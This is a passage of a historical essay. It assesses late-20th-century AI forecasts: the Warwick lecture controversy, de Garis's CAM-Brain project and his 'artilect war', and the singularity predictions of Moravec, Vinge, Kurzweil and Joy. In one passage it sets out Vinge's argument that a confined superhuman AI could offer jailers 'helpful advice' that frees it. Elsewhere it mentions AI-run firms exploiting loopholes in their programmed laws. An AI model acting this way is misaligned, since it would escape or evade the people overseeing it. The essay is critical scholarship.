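The Royal Institution defended its choice of Warwick. Alan Winter, its director of operations, told Times Higher Education that it had received 28 complaints, that a number of them looked remarkably similar, and that "there's a certain sector that has it in for Kevin". Twenty-eight is not many, and the similarities suggest an organised campaign, but the complaints could still have been correct. The committee had considered reporting the Institution to the advertising regulator for calling Warwick an AI expert, but decided against it. Winter replied that Warwick was a respected academic and a good communicator, and that the lectures were not a showcase for his research. Warwick said that they were "all about exciting kids and people about science",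 but neither man addressed whether Warwick was an AI expert.

The lectures themselves may have been sensible. In *A Christmas cheer*, a letter to the same paper, Rayner (2001) wrote that he had attended all of them with his youngest son and found them balanced and thought-provoking. He thought it sad that academics seemed invariably to criticise any scientist who reached a wide audience. He also rebuked the society for calling the lectures "sensationalist", a word that Colton had not used. The committee had expected Warwick to spare the children the slavery prediction, but it objected to the authority that the invitation gave him. That objection was reasonable, since the notice for his Oxford talk the following March, Cafe Scientifique Oxford's *When will cyborgs rule the world?* (2001), listed the Christmas Lectures among his credentials.

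Warwick attributed the hostility to jealousy, telling the *Guardian* in 2001 that putting himself out on a limb "probably makes a few people jealous". He had suggested to the Times Higher Education interviewer that it was arrogant to argue that humans will always be more intelligent than machines. That is a fair reply to Penrose, but the SSAISB had made no such claim. Nearly twenty years later he told Abram that he had always had "hassle" from a particular group at Sussex, who wrote online about his publicity machine.

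In the same interview, Warwick said that at the time of the first implant his team was also working on an AI system that remixed pop songs, with a band made up of Elvis Costello's four younger brothers. He expected a creative machine to interest people, but "Nobody much was interested", while the implant made news around the world. This is his own account and it flatters him, but the pop project was close to the work on melodies that Colton held up as proper AI, and the press apparently ignored it even when it came from a professor as quotable as Warwick.

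### An argument about the danger itself

Alan Bundy, a professor of AI at Edinburgh, later supplied the kind of argument that the committee had left out. By then Stephen Hawking had told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Bundy (2017), in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity*, cited *March of the Machines* as a source of the fear that superintelligent machines would keep people as pets or kill them all, and replied in steps:

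1. Intelligence is not a single scale, like IQ, up which machines are climbing. There are many kinds of it, and AI develops in many directions at once.
2. AI systems are therefore brilliant in narrow areas and useless elsewhere. Deep Blue could beat the world chess champion but couldn't move a piece on a physical board.
3. The areas of competence will widen, but the areas of stupidity will never vanish.
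4. People see a machine do one clever thing and assume that it is clever in general, so they trust it where it will fail. That threatens individuals, and it is the problem to work on.

The first step is right, but it weakens Warwick's case less than that of anyone who plots machine intelligence as a single rising line, because he told Abram that a machine is intelligent in a different way from a human, as a cow or a spider is. The danger also remains, since a machine could be dangerous with only the kinds of intelligence that bring power. The second step fairly described the systems that Bundy listed, the latest of them from 2016, but it is out of date now that one AI model can write software, prove theorems and answer questions on almost any subject.

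Bundy accepted that a stupid machine could threaten everyone in one case, if people gave it control of weapons of mass destruction. His example was the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's 1983 plan to shoot down Soviet missiles from space. The system would have had to act within seconds, leaving no time for a person to check. Early-warning systems had already mistaken a moonrise and a flock of geese for an attack, but people had been there to stop any retaliation. Bundy and many other computer scientists argued that a false alarm would probably start the war that the system was meant to prevent. Warwick had used a similar case, an automatic missile system that might choose to fire first, but he based his conclusion on how intelligent the machine would be. Although the two men disagreed about nearly everything else in the subject, both described a war that starts because no person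 can stop it.

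## Hugo de Garis and the "artilect war"

Hugo de Garis predicted a war between people over whether to build machines far more intelligent than humans. He called such a machine an "artilect", from "artificial intellect", and expected the war to kill billions of people late in the 21st century. Unlike Warwick, whose research was mostly in control engineering, de Garis spent seventeen years of his career trying to build an artificial brain, while telling reporters that the work might end in catastrophe.

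De Garis comes from Sydney and started out in theoretical physics. He earned a doctorate in Brussels in 1992 and the next year joined ATR, a telecommunications research laboratory near Kyoto.

### An artificial brain by 2001

De Garis called his project at ATR CAM-Brain, and in 1993 he set its goal, an artificial brain with a billion artificial neurons by 2001. An artificial neuron is a simple unit that adds up incoming signals and sends one out if the total is high enough. Neural networks of the time typically had tens or hundreds of them. De Garis thought that a network of a thousand was already too complex for people to design, so he proposed to evolve it. De Garis, Korkin and Shimohara (2000), in *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains*, described the method:

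1. Set up reprogrammable chips, whose wiring software can change, to behave as a cube of 13,824 cells. Scatter neurons through the cube and give every cell a random growth instruction, such as "go straight" or "turn left".
2. Let the neurons grow. Branches spread from cell to cell, following the instructions, until they connect the neurons into a network.
3. Send test signals through the network and score its output against the output the engineers want.
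4. Do this for a population of 30 to 100 networks, keep the best, copy them with random changes, and repeat for several hundred generations.

One run could test 60,000 networks to produce a single module. A run took up to 69 minutes on a special-purpose computer from MIT, so a brain of ten thousand modules would have taken about 500 days. The CAM-Brain Machine, which the Colorado firm Genobyte built from 72 reprogrammable chips, completed a run in about a second. It could also hold about 32,000 finished modules in memory and run them together, in principle fast enough to control a robot.

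Before Genobyte delivered the machine, the group evolved sample modules in software. One worked as a timer that stayed silent for thirty steps, fired for twenty, then stopped. Another fired much more often in response to a line moving steadily across its inputs than to random noise, as some cells in a cat's visual system do. These were respectable results, but each module did one small job and did not learn after it had evolved.

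In *Building Artificial Brains*, a paper for a university course called "AI Hope and Hype", McLennan (1999) admired the machine but saw a gap in the plan. De Garis's group believed that people could not design a network of a thousand neurons, yet it expected people to design the architecture connecting 32,000 such networks, a problem it had hardly begun to work on.

The neuron count also fell short. In a 1997 seminar abstract, *ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*, de Garis expected to reach a billion neurons on time. He also hoped that Japan would launch a national project in which 2,000 "evolutionary engineers" would build a brain of ten million modules by 2005. By the end of 1998 the target was at most 40 million neurons, 4 per cent of the original goal. De Garis and colleagues still called the billion "reachable if we really want".

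### The kitten and the unpaid bill

The group chose a robot kitten called Robokoneko for its artificial brain to control. McLennan reported that the group's members freely admitted choosing a kitten to attract the media. When de Garis visited a Californian laboratory, he told Bashor (1999), in *Robot To Demonstrate Evolvable Neural Network Hardware*, that he would consider himself successful if the kitten kept an average person amused for half an hour. He also called his own laboratory "a bit fringey".

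De Garis's 1997 schedule called for the robot kitten's body to be finished by the end of that year. In March 1999 the kitten still existed only in simulation, where a crude version made of blocks could walk, veer left, bow and do the breast stroke. ATR closed the laboratory in February 2001. It had not produced a working robot brain.

De Garis had left a year earlier for Starlab, a research company in Brussels, which bought its own CAM-Brain Machine for half a million dollars. According to his account, which Broderick (2002) reposted to a mailing list as *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*, the machine arrived in the summer of 2000, and switching it on often cut the power to the whole building. It worked properly once Starlab moved to larger premises, but the chief executive had not paid the full price, so the engineer who had designed the hardware used his remote access for updates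 to turn it off. De Garis was still hoping for a loan to pay the engineer when Starlab went bankrupt in June 2001. He had seen the machine run for about a month.

This is de Garis's side of a quarrel, and he admitted to bitter feelings towards both of the other men. Still, he had little reason to invent a story in which a decade's work depended on one unpaid supplier. The timing of events in his account also shows how far his public statements ran ahead of his results. In a February essay, *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, de Garis (2001) announced that his team was starting to build the world's first artificial brain, with nearly 100 million neurons, and would reach a billion in about four years. His later account gave the machine 64,000 modules of 1,000 neurons each, or 64 million in total.

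He moved to Utah State University, where by 2002 his group had turned to quantum computing. He believed that a quantum computer could test every possible network at once and so make evolving them unnecessary. Such a computer can represent all the candidates together, but a measurement returns only one of them, so the known speed-up for a blind search is much smaller than he implied. In 2006 he went to China, working at Wuhan University and then at Xiamen University. There he began a "China-Brain Project" in 2008, with a four-year grant of 3 million yuan (about $436,000) to build a brain of 15,000 modules. He retired in 2010, before the grant ended.

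### From household robots to war

De Garis published a book on the artilect war in 2005 and condensed it into a paper for a 2008 conference on AGI. In *The Artilect War*, he expected the trouble to start with useful products. Household robots would improve every year, and the industry making them would become the largest in the world. As robots came closer to human intelligence, people would divide into three camps over whether to limit it.

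De Garis called the people who want to build artilects Cosmists. They believe, almost as a religion, that human lives are puny beside the universe and that humanity's destiny is to create something higher. Terrans, named after the Latin for earth, put human survival first. They fear that artilects might come to see people as pests, and they call the Cosmists selfish for gambling with everybody's lives. Cyborgs want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their brains. Some of them hope this would end the quarrel, since everyone could take part. De Garis thought it would make things worse, because Terrans would see little difference between an advanced cyborg and an artilect, and would act sooner the more cyborgs they met.

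In de Garis's scenario, humans cannot defeat artilects once they exist, so the Terrans have to strike while they can still kill the people who would build them. The Cosmists expect this and arm themselves in advance. The conflict begins with assassinations of company heads and arson at robot factories. The Terrans then seize the world government that de Garis thought likely by mid-century and start a purge. The Cosmists retaliate, and billions of people die, which he called "gigadeath".

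While at Xiamen, de Garis told Bruno Bayley in an interview for VICE that he rejected "the Terminator scenario" of machines rising against their makers, because people would become alarmed before the machines got really smart. He did think that artilects, if anyone built them, might wipe people out without malice, for instance because they decided that oxygen was bad for their circuits. He compared this to the bacteria he killed by walking across a carpet. Careful advocates later also argued that a machine needn't hate people to destroy them.

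De Garis was an odd person to raise the alarm about human extinction, because he had told his readers that he could accept it. In the 2001 essay he said that he was both a Cosmist and a Terran, but his reasons leaned to the Cosmist side. He wrote that a single artilect would be "worth" a trillion trillion trillion human beings, so never building one would be a greater tragedy than the extinction of humanity, though he admitted that this sounded monstrous. He also opposed stopping the work, on the grounds that brain-like computers would be too useful for the next thirty years or so, and wanted people to know what was coming so that they could choose.

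### What the large numbers measure

De Garis's case for godlike machines rests on a comparison of speeds. He gave the human brain about 10¹¹ neurons, each with 10⁴ connections, and let each connection carry at most 10 signals a second:

10¹¹ × 10⁴ × 10 = 10¹⁶ bits a second

His machine is an object small enough to hold, with about 10²⁴ atoms. Each atom stores one bit and can switch in a femtosecond, so 10¹⁵ times a second:

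10²⁴ × 10¹⁵ = 10³⁹ bits a second

He rounded this up to 10⁴⁰ and divided it by the figure for the brain to get 10²⁴, or "trillions of trillions". Without the rounding, the result is 10²³. He calculated 10⁵² bits a second for an artilect the size of an asteroid. In the 2001 essay he had given 10⁵⁵, although the number of atoms and the switching speed he used there multiply to 10⁵¹.

An error by a factor of ten thousand barely matters here, because the calculation counts how often switches flip, which is a poor measure of intelligence. A machine could make 10³⁹ switches a second just by turning the same bits on and off. De Garis himself gave a counterexample in 2008, when he wrote that the best supercomputers were already close to the brain's 10¹⁶ bits a second and yet "far from being intelligent by human standards". Two machines can therefore run at the same speed but differ enormously in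 what they can do.

De Garis conceded in his 2001 essay that speed and size "do not automatically equate to massive intelligence", though he thought them prerequisites. In the body of his 2008 paper, the machine becomes godlike only "if" neuroscience shows how to make it intelligent. But the version that sounded scientific was in the abstract, where he dropped the condition and put the artilects' minds "trillions of trillions of times above the human level".

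The hardware didn't arrive on schedule either. De Garis expected one bit per atom by about 2020, and no handheld device of 2026 stores anything like 10²⁴ bits. Heat is another obstacle, because an ordinary computer erases information as it works and each erased bit releases a minimum amount of heat. At 10³⁹ bits a second and room temperature, the handheld machine would give off more than ten times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the earth. De Garis proposed reversible computing, which in principle avoids this heat by never erasing anything.

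The war de Garis predicted would require only machines somewhat more capable than people and a large number of people who are frightened of them. Even the most capable AI systems of 2026 run on chips far below the limits he described. He could have made his argument without figures in the trillions, and fewer colleagues would have taken it for science fiction.

### The death toll

De Garis got his billions of deaths by extending a graph. It shows about 1 million dead in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. The only other point on it is the artilect war, with "billions", so the prediction itself sits among the data. Extending the three real points to a war in 2085 gives very different answers, depending on the curve:

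| Curve through de Garis's figures | Deaths in a war in 2085 |
|---|---|
| Straight line from 1815 to 1945 | 100 to 210 million |
| Constant percentage growth from 1815 to 1945 | 3 to 14 billion |
| Constant percentage growth from 1918 to 1945 | 6 to 420 billion |

Each range reflects his own uncertainty about the Second World War. Only the curves with percentage growth reach billions of deaths, and the steepest gives a toll many times the number of people alive. The results also depend on which wars are included. The Taiping Rebellion in China killed some 20 million people or more between 1850 and 1864, about as many as the First World War, and including it would flatten the curve. No war since 1945 has come near the Second World War's toll, although weapons have become far more destructive.

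De Garis also gave a total for people killed for political reasons in the 20th century, including deaths in purges and genocides as well as wars. It was 200 million in the 2001 essay and 300 million in the 2008 paper, and he didn't explain the change. He didn't need this figure to show that a war with a billion deaths is conceivable, because countries already have enough nuclear weapons for one. The toll is the least far-fetched part of his forecast, but it is doubtful that people would fight such a war over artilects.

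### The politics of the forecast

Some of de Garis's steps are real arguments. He wrote that the American and Chinese defence ministries could not let each other get ahead in intelligent soldier robots, so neither would stop developing them. Warwick had made a similar point about missile systems, and rivalry between states is now one of the main worries of people who work on AI policy. But the argument fits badly with de Garis's view that a world government was likely by mid-century, since such a government would presumably end the rivalry that made the research unstoppable.

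The first-strike argument resembles preventive war, a concept from political science in which a country attacks a rising rival because it expects to lose if it waits. The argument works only if the Terrans believe that artilects would probably be deadly and that no milder measure would stop them. De Garis gives reasons for the first belief but hardly any for the second. His Terrans take over the government of the world before they can begin their purge, so they could close the robot factories and inspect the laboratories instead. That would stop artilects more surely than killing Cosmists, because designs can survive the people who made them.

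De Garis's best argument came from his own laboratory. The Terrans say that artilects will be too complex to predict, because engineers will have to evolve them instead of designing them. De Garis and colleagues had written about the module that detected moving lines that "we have no idea how the circuit does what it does", and they predicted that almost nobody would care how one module among millions worked. McLennan thought that this gave up too easily, since the machine made it possible to record every signal in a circuit and study it. Both had a point, because developers now train neural networks whose workings they only partly understand, and a field of research called interpretability tries to find out what happens inside them. De Garis raised this concern in the 1990s with actual examples, while Warwick had none for human farms.

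The Terrans' complaint that Cosmists would risk other people's lives without their consent is also serious, whether or not it leads to war. De Garis's evidence that it would was mostly informal polls of his audiences. At the end of his talks, he asked for a show of hands on whether humanity should build godlike machines despite the risk that they might wipe people out. He reported that the results usually fell between 60/40 and 40/60, and concluded that such an even split would make the war more bitter.

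People who come to a lecture on artilects are a poor sample of humanity, and they had just heard de Garis's version of the question. He noticed that most of them, like him, were "highly ambivalent", which seems to suggest a long argument more than a war of extermination. The vote also undermines his scenario in which the Terrans accept the death of "a few million Cosmists" to save billions, because if half of humanity were Cosmist, there would be billions of them.

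The forecast is therefore a sensational warning, though some of its arguments are not sensational. De Garis told his readers in 2001 that he could see "no way out" of the war, but nothing he offered supports that much confidence. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, later read the scenario as a religious apocalypse.

### How people responded

Television played up de Garis's warnings. In a mailing-list post titled *Hugo de Garis*, Moss (2000) described a Discovery Channel documentary that showed the Bomb, human skulls and de Garis looking serious beside his Brain Machine. De Garis agreed on camera that he was a sort of Frankenstein, and said that he would die peacefully in his bed but feared for his grandchildren.

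Two days later another subscriber to the list, Anders Sandberg, who would go on to study AI risk at Oxford, wrote that de Garis was exaggerating. Sandberg gave him credit for thinking ahead, but thought he might worsen the conflict by outlining it beforehand "in a very cartoonish manner". This second criticism is a good one, and it follows from de Garis's own theory. If the Cosmists arm because they have read the Terrans' reasons for striking first, then publishing those reasons brings the war nearer.

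Some colleagues wondered about de Garis's sanity. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalled, in a profile called *Hugo de Garis*, that another computer scientist had asked whether he was "truly insane or not". Goertzel, who wanted to build human-level AI himself, did not think he was insane. He admired the CAM-Brain Machine and called de Garis's dilemma real, but found the predicted war much less convincing than the engineering. If another world war came, he expected people to fight it over religion, money and national pride. De Garis told him that real AI was "still many decades away", a more cautious forecast than Ray Kurzweil's, but one that newspapers were unlikely to lead with.

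In 2000 Chris Malcolm, a robotics researcher at Edinburgh, put a direct rebuttal online. *Why robots won't rule the world* collected arguments against the idea that superintelligent machines would supersede people. Malcolm was surprised that so many well-educated people took the idea seriously, and thought this made it worth explaining why it was "silly". Explaining was more useful than the SSAISB's policy of not predicting, though he called the idea silly before giving his reasons. His rebuttal also did not fully address de Garis's forecast. Terrans could start a war over artilects even if they were wrong about the danger, so a proof that robots won't rule would help only if the people who feared them believed it.

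Warwick's reaction is less clear. Knowledge (XXG)'s *Hugo de Garis*, a garbled copy of an old Wikipedia entry, lists him among the critics for calling the scenario a "hellish nightmare". But that phrase describes how bad the war would be, and Warwick is unlikely to have objected to a forecast for being grim, since his own book included human labour camps. De Garis gave a fuller account in 2000. He wrote that he had asked Warwick whether he was a Terran or a Cosmist, and that Warwick had said he was against building artilects. De Garis felt a shiver go up his spine and was reminded of the Russian revolutionaries whose intellectual disagreement had ended in civil war.

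## Forecasts of a technological singularity

Hans Moravec, a robotics professor at Carnegie Mellon University, expected much the same machines as Warwick and de Garis did, and he looked forward to them. He predicted that robots would match human intelligence by about 2040 and then replace humanity. In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 profile for the American magazine *Wired*, Platt wondered why Moravec seemed "so crazy-cheerful about the whole thing".

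Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, gave the idea of a singularity its modern form and was worried by it. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor of reading machines and music synthesizers who held no academic post, promised that the singularity would end disease, poverty and eventually death. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, read Kurzweil and Moravec and was horrified. Of the three, only Vinge and Joy warned of danger. A computer scientist who came across the word "singularity" in 2005 probably did so through Kurzweil, and would have associated it with living forever at least as much as with danger.

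### Moravec and Vinge on what comes after

Moravec had better credentials for making predictions about robots than Warwick or de Garis. According to Slate Star Codex, one of his papers on robot sensors has over a thousand citations, and *Encyclopaedia Britannica* invited him to write its article on robotics. He also knew how badly robots worked, having spent most of the 1970s teaching one to cross a room. By 1979 it succeeded three times out of four but took five hours to travel 90 feet.

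Moravec described to Platt a future in which robots take over one kind of work after another until whole corporations run without people, and a tax on those firms pays everyone a pension from birth. Platt asked whether the firms would look for loopholes in the laws programmed into them, as human firms do. Moravec agreed that the arrangement was unstable, and said that designing the machines and the laws that control them would be the most important thing humanity ever did. He also imagined a firm going bankrupt and leaving its research robots in space, where they would evolve unsupervised into "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife".

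Moravec regarded intelligent robots as humanity's descendants and welcomed the prospect of their succession, so he did not see it as a reason to slow down. According to Platt, Joseph Weizenbaum, a retired MIT computer scientist, complained that Moravec's book *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and Penrose twice called some of its ideas "horrific". Their objection was moral and did not depend on whether the book's dates were right.

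*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, has an abstract as alarming as anything Warwick told a newspaper. Vinge wrote that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." The body of the paper is more careful. Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave fixed dates and said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also wrote that, if he was wrong, growth in computing power would begin to level off in the early 2000s because designers could not cope with the complexity of the chips, and nothing would ever "wake up". He later gave a talk called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?" (2007), which is listed in his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and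 a bibliography*.

Vinge's best arguments are about control. The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested confining a superhuman machine and using only the results it produced. Vinge asked readers to imagine themselves as prisoners whose jailers thought a million times more slowly than they did. He argued that over some years of their own time, the prisoners could surely offer "helpful advice" that happened to free them. Vinge also distrusted rules built into the machine, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable, and competition would then favour more dangerous machines. Competition may not always have that effect, since customers also pay for reliability, but readers can see the premises of both arguments and dispute them, and neither argument depends on the date he forecast.

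Vernor Vinge's 1993 paper "The Coming Technological Singularity" is, on the whole, careful advocacy with a sensational abstract. But Vinge went too far when he wrote that if the singularity can happen, it will, even if every government understands and fears the threat. That is a strong claim about politics, and he offered little evidence for it.

### From a retina to a date

Unlike Warwick, these forecasters showed how they calculated their dates. Moravec (1998) gave the clearest calculation in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, where he measured computers in millions of instructions per second (MIPS).

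1. The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, detects edges and movement at about a million points in an image, ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain takes about 100 million MIPS.
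4. Plot how much computing power $1,000 has bought in each year, and extend the curve until it reaches 100 million MIPS. Moravec read off the 2020s.

Moravec, in *Rise of the Robots*, a 1999 article for *Scientific American*, estimated that a typical personal computer would have to become a million times more powerful, which takes about twenty doublings. The date then depends on how long each doubling takes and on whether the estimate for the brain is right:

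| Computing power the brain needs | Doubling every year | Every 18 months | Every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's 100 million MIPS | 2019 | 2029 | 2039 |
| A thousand times more | 2029 | 2044 | 2059 |
| A million times more | 2039 | 2059 | 2079 |

Moravec wrote that closing the gap would take 30 or 40 years at the present pace. But by his own account, computers had doubled in power every year during the 1990s, and at that rate the gap would close in 20 years. He expected robots with human intelligence by 2040.

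In 1978, in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Hans Moravec wrongly suggested that machines might equal humans "perhaps by the next decade". *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) lists his revisions. He estimated the brain's computing power at a million MIPS in the 1970s, at 10 million in the mid-1980s, when he compared the retina and brain by their numbers of neurons, and at 100 million in the 1990s, when he compared them by volume. His forecast date moved from the 1980s to about 2030, partly because his early forecasts had assumed a project on the scale of the Apollo moon landings that nobody funded. A colleague who remembered the 1978 forecast had some reason to doubt the later ones, though the later calculation was much more careful.

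In *The Singularity Is Near* and the questions and answers he published with it in 2005, Kurzweil used the same method as Moravec but put the brain at 10¹⁶ calculations a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by 2020, although *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to the same book, gives about 2023. He expected human-level AI to follow by the end of the 2020s. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a sceptical account of his forecasts, quotes his repeated claim that an AI will be able to "do everything that any human being can do" by 2029.

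The appendix also has a mathematical argument for why computing should keep accelerating. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumed that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to power:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V, so dW/dt = c₁c₂W

The solution is W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), which is ordinary exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the rate of growth itself rises, and Kurzweil thought this matched a century of data. But the second equation assumes that each unit of computing adds the same amount of knowledge no matter how much people already know. Growth slows if discoveries get harder to make, a possibility that Good's argument for an intelligence explosion also leaves out.

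Kurzweil chose 2045 as the date of the singularity because he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. His preferred curve has no special point that would mark a singularity. He wrote down another equation in which knowledge becomes infinite at a definite moment, but rejected it because matter and energy are finite. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, found it unclear why a profound transformation should wait until 2045 when Kurzweil expected such remarkable things in the early 2030s.

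### Hardware, software and flattening curves

The most common objection was that a fast computer is useless without the right program. Kurzweil granted in Edge's *The Singularity* that the software was more controversial than the hardware. McDermott, who had warned in 1984 of an AI winter, reviewed Kurzweil's book for the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2006. He thought human-level AI was possible in principle but did not accept that Kurzweil's trends showed researchers would build it.

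Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, told an interviewer that Kurzweil's and Moravec's books mixed solid ideas with crazy ones so thoroughly that he struggled to separate them. He had left the singularity out of one of his own books because the idea rather disgusted him. In remarks reproduced in the blog post *Hofstadter on AI*, he said he was "very glad" that AI still had a long way to go, and that Kurzweil's optimism showed a deeply pessimistic view of the human mind. These remarks are some evidence of how distasteful the subject was to a thinker who knew it well, but they explain less about what was wrong with the forecast.

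John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, criticized Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in The New York Review of Books in April 1999, calling it an extended reflection on Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Searle relied on his "Chinese room" argument, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows rules well enough to hold a conversation in it without understanding a word. Kurzweil complained there that Searle had attacked a caricature of the book. Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*, called the argument "hoary". The argument does little to refute forecasts of what machines will do, because the person in the room still gives the right answers, and a machine could likewise plan a war without understanding it.

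Kurzweil's answer on software was that scientists would copy it from the brain. Brain scanners were improving every year, and he considered it "conservative" to expect effective models of every brain region by the mid-2020s. Moravec had a better answer. He acknowledged that many long-time AI researchers scoffed at the idea of intelligent machines within decades and suggested a few centuries. But he pointed out that their computers had stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, because falling prices had led to more and cheaper machines, so thirty disappointing years were weak evidence of what faster computers could do. Programs had improved once power began to rise. At 10 MIPS, programs that read printed text relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters, while past 100 MIPS they could learn unfamiliar typefaces from examples. He said he would be proved wrong if robots still could not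 master some human or animal skill once they had enough power to match a whole brain.

Another objection was that exponential growth stops. Fisher and Severini describe a forerunner of Kurzweil, the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal extraction doubled. He later extended it to human thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2017 Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's AI laboratory, gave the example of the iPod. The storage in a $400 model doubled almost every year from 2002 to 2007, when it reached 160 gigabytes. At that rate a 2017 model would have held 160,000 gigabytes, but people had no use for so much, and the best iPhone held 256.

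Kurzweil accepted that every technology levels off, but argued that another then takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes, so overall growth in computing power continues. Moravec recalled that in the mid-1970s experienced engineers wrote many articles warning that chips were near their limits, after which progress sped up. These replies explain why progress in computing need not stop when one technology levels off, but they don't show that the next one will arrive on time, and the forecast dates depend on that.

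The estimate of the brain's computing power was the least certain number. Vinge reported a 1992 workshop at which some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while others thought the gap might be a factor of ten billion. Kurzweil calculated that simulating every neuron in detail would take 10¹⁹ calculations a second, a thousand times his working figure. He argued in 2000 that such errors hardly mattered, because being wrong by a factor of a thousand would delay the date by only nine years. As the table above shows, that is about right if computing power doubles every year, but the delay is twenty years if it doubles every two.

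Few of these critics thought the machines were impossible. In *The Singularity Is Far*, a reply to Kurzweil's book, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson allowed that superintelligent AI might exist in a century, though he thought it less likely than people commonly supposed. John McCarthy, who gave AI its name, used to say that human-level AI was between five and five hundred years away. The critics disliked Kurzweil's certainty and his religious tone. He called the singularity humanity's "destiny", and when a documentary maker asked him whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet." Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, called the idea "a new religion" in *When Humans & Machines Merge*, a magazine profile of Kurzweil. Asked there whether he could be wrong, Kurzweil conceded only that the singularity might take a few years longer.

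### Bill Joy's proposal

Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in April 2000, drew heavily on Kurzweil and Moravec. Joy thought that recent progress in molecular electronics would keep Moore's Law going for another thirty years, making computers in 2030 about a million times as powerful as those of 2000. He wrote that this would be enough to make possible what Kurzweil and Moravec imagined. He worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) and robotics because all of them might produce things that copy themselves. An engineered microbe or self-copying machine could spread from a single mistake, unlike a bomb, which explodes once, and making one might require knowledge more than rare materials or large factories. Joy proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up development of the most dangerous technologies and limiting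 the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons.

Joy's argument about microbes did not depend on any forecast, but his fear of robots depended on the assumption, which Kurzweil and Moravec had also made, that faster computers would lead to intelligent ones. He also wrote that humanity was on the cusp of "the further perfection of extreme evil", a phrase that helped the essay get noticed but made it easier to dismiss as gloom.

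Scientists argued with Joy's essay, whereas most had not engaged with Warwick's claims. John Seely Brown, the chief scientist at Xerox, and the historian Paul Duguid replied that Joy had considered the technology but not how society would respond to it. Public protest, for instance, had already slowed genetically modified crops. They also thought that intelligent robots were much further off than he feared. Although the subject disgusted Hofstadter, he thought it worth a public debate. On 1 April 2000 he brought Joy, Kurzweil and Moravec together with several sceptics at Stanford University to discuss whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100.

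Kurzweil thought relinquishment would make things worse by driving work underground and leaving responsible scientists without the tools they needed for defence. This argument is persuasive for microbes, which a small laboratory can grow in secret. It is less persuasive for AI as it has developed, because training the most capable models takes enormous data centres that are hard to hide. His proposed defence against a dangerous AI was "a yet more intelligent AI", which leaves open how anyone would keep that one safe. He referred readers to a chapter of his book for more detail.

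Joy's opponents also made alarming forecasts. The Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper, quoted Kurzweil as giving humanity "a 50% chance of survival" and adding that people always accused him of being an optimist. It quoted Moravec as saying that "humans clearly face extinction". Even Brooks, who doubted the timetables, thought that people would not be the same species in a few generations.

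### The forecasts in late 2026

The long-range forecasts have held up much better than critics expected, because AI models can now do so much intellectual work. Vinge's window runs until 2030, so he may still be right. Kurzweil's 2029 forecast is harder to meet because it covers everything a person can do, including physical work, and robots are still far behind people at ordinary chores. Moravec's 2040 looks reasonable, and perhaps even late for intellectual work.

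The shorter-range forecasts were less accurate. Moravec expected that by 2010 robots as big as people would be dusting, delivering packages and taking out the rubbish. Kurzweil expected that medicine could overcome most major diseases by the 2010s and that desktop machines could make almost any product in the 2020s. Neither has happened, and no one has an effective model of the whole brain.

Their predictions about hardware can be checked too. A graphics card that went on sale for $999 in 2025 does about 56 trillion calculations a second, a little over half of the 100 trillion that Moravec predicted by 2030, so he was nearly right. The formula in Kurzweil's appendix gives about 10¹⁷ calculations a second for $1,000 in 2026, roughly two thousand times what the card can do. AI programs often use less precise arithmetic, which runs some thirty times faster on the same card, but even then the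 card is about sixty times slower than the formula predicts. Growth in computing power slowed down, as the critics had said it might.

If human-level AI arrives in 2029, Kurzweil will have been right about the date but wrong about the method. He expected cheap computers running software that scientists had copied from the brain. Companies instead spent billions of dollars on data centres and trained neural networks on huge collections of text. Moravec came closer, predicting in 1998 that big computers at a factory would learn from large training sets and that the results would then be copied into many smaller machines. Yet he thought nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar computer to imitate one human when real ones were so cheap. His own point about copying implied that companies could spread the cost of one trained system over millions of users, but he overlooked this.

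His central claim, that AI improves as researchers get more computing power, was well argued in 1998 and has held up since. He supported it with evidence from his own field and said how it could fail. It may yet fail for robots, since a machine with plenty of computing power still can't tidy an unfamiliar kitchen as reliably as a person.

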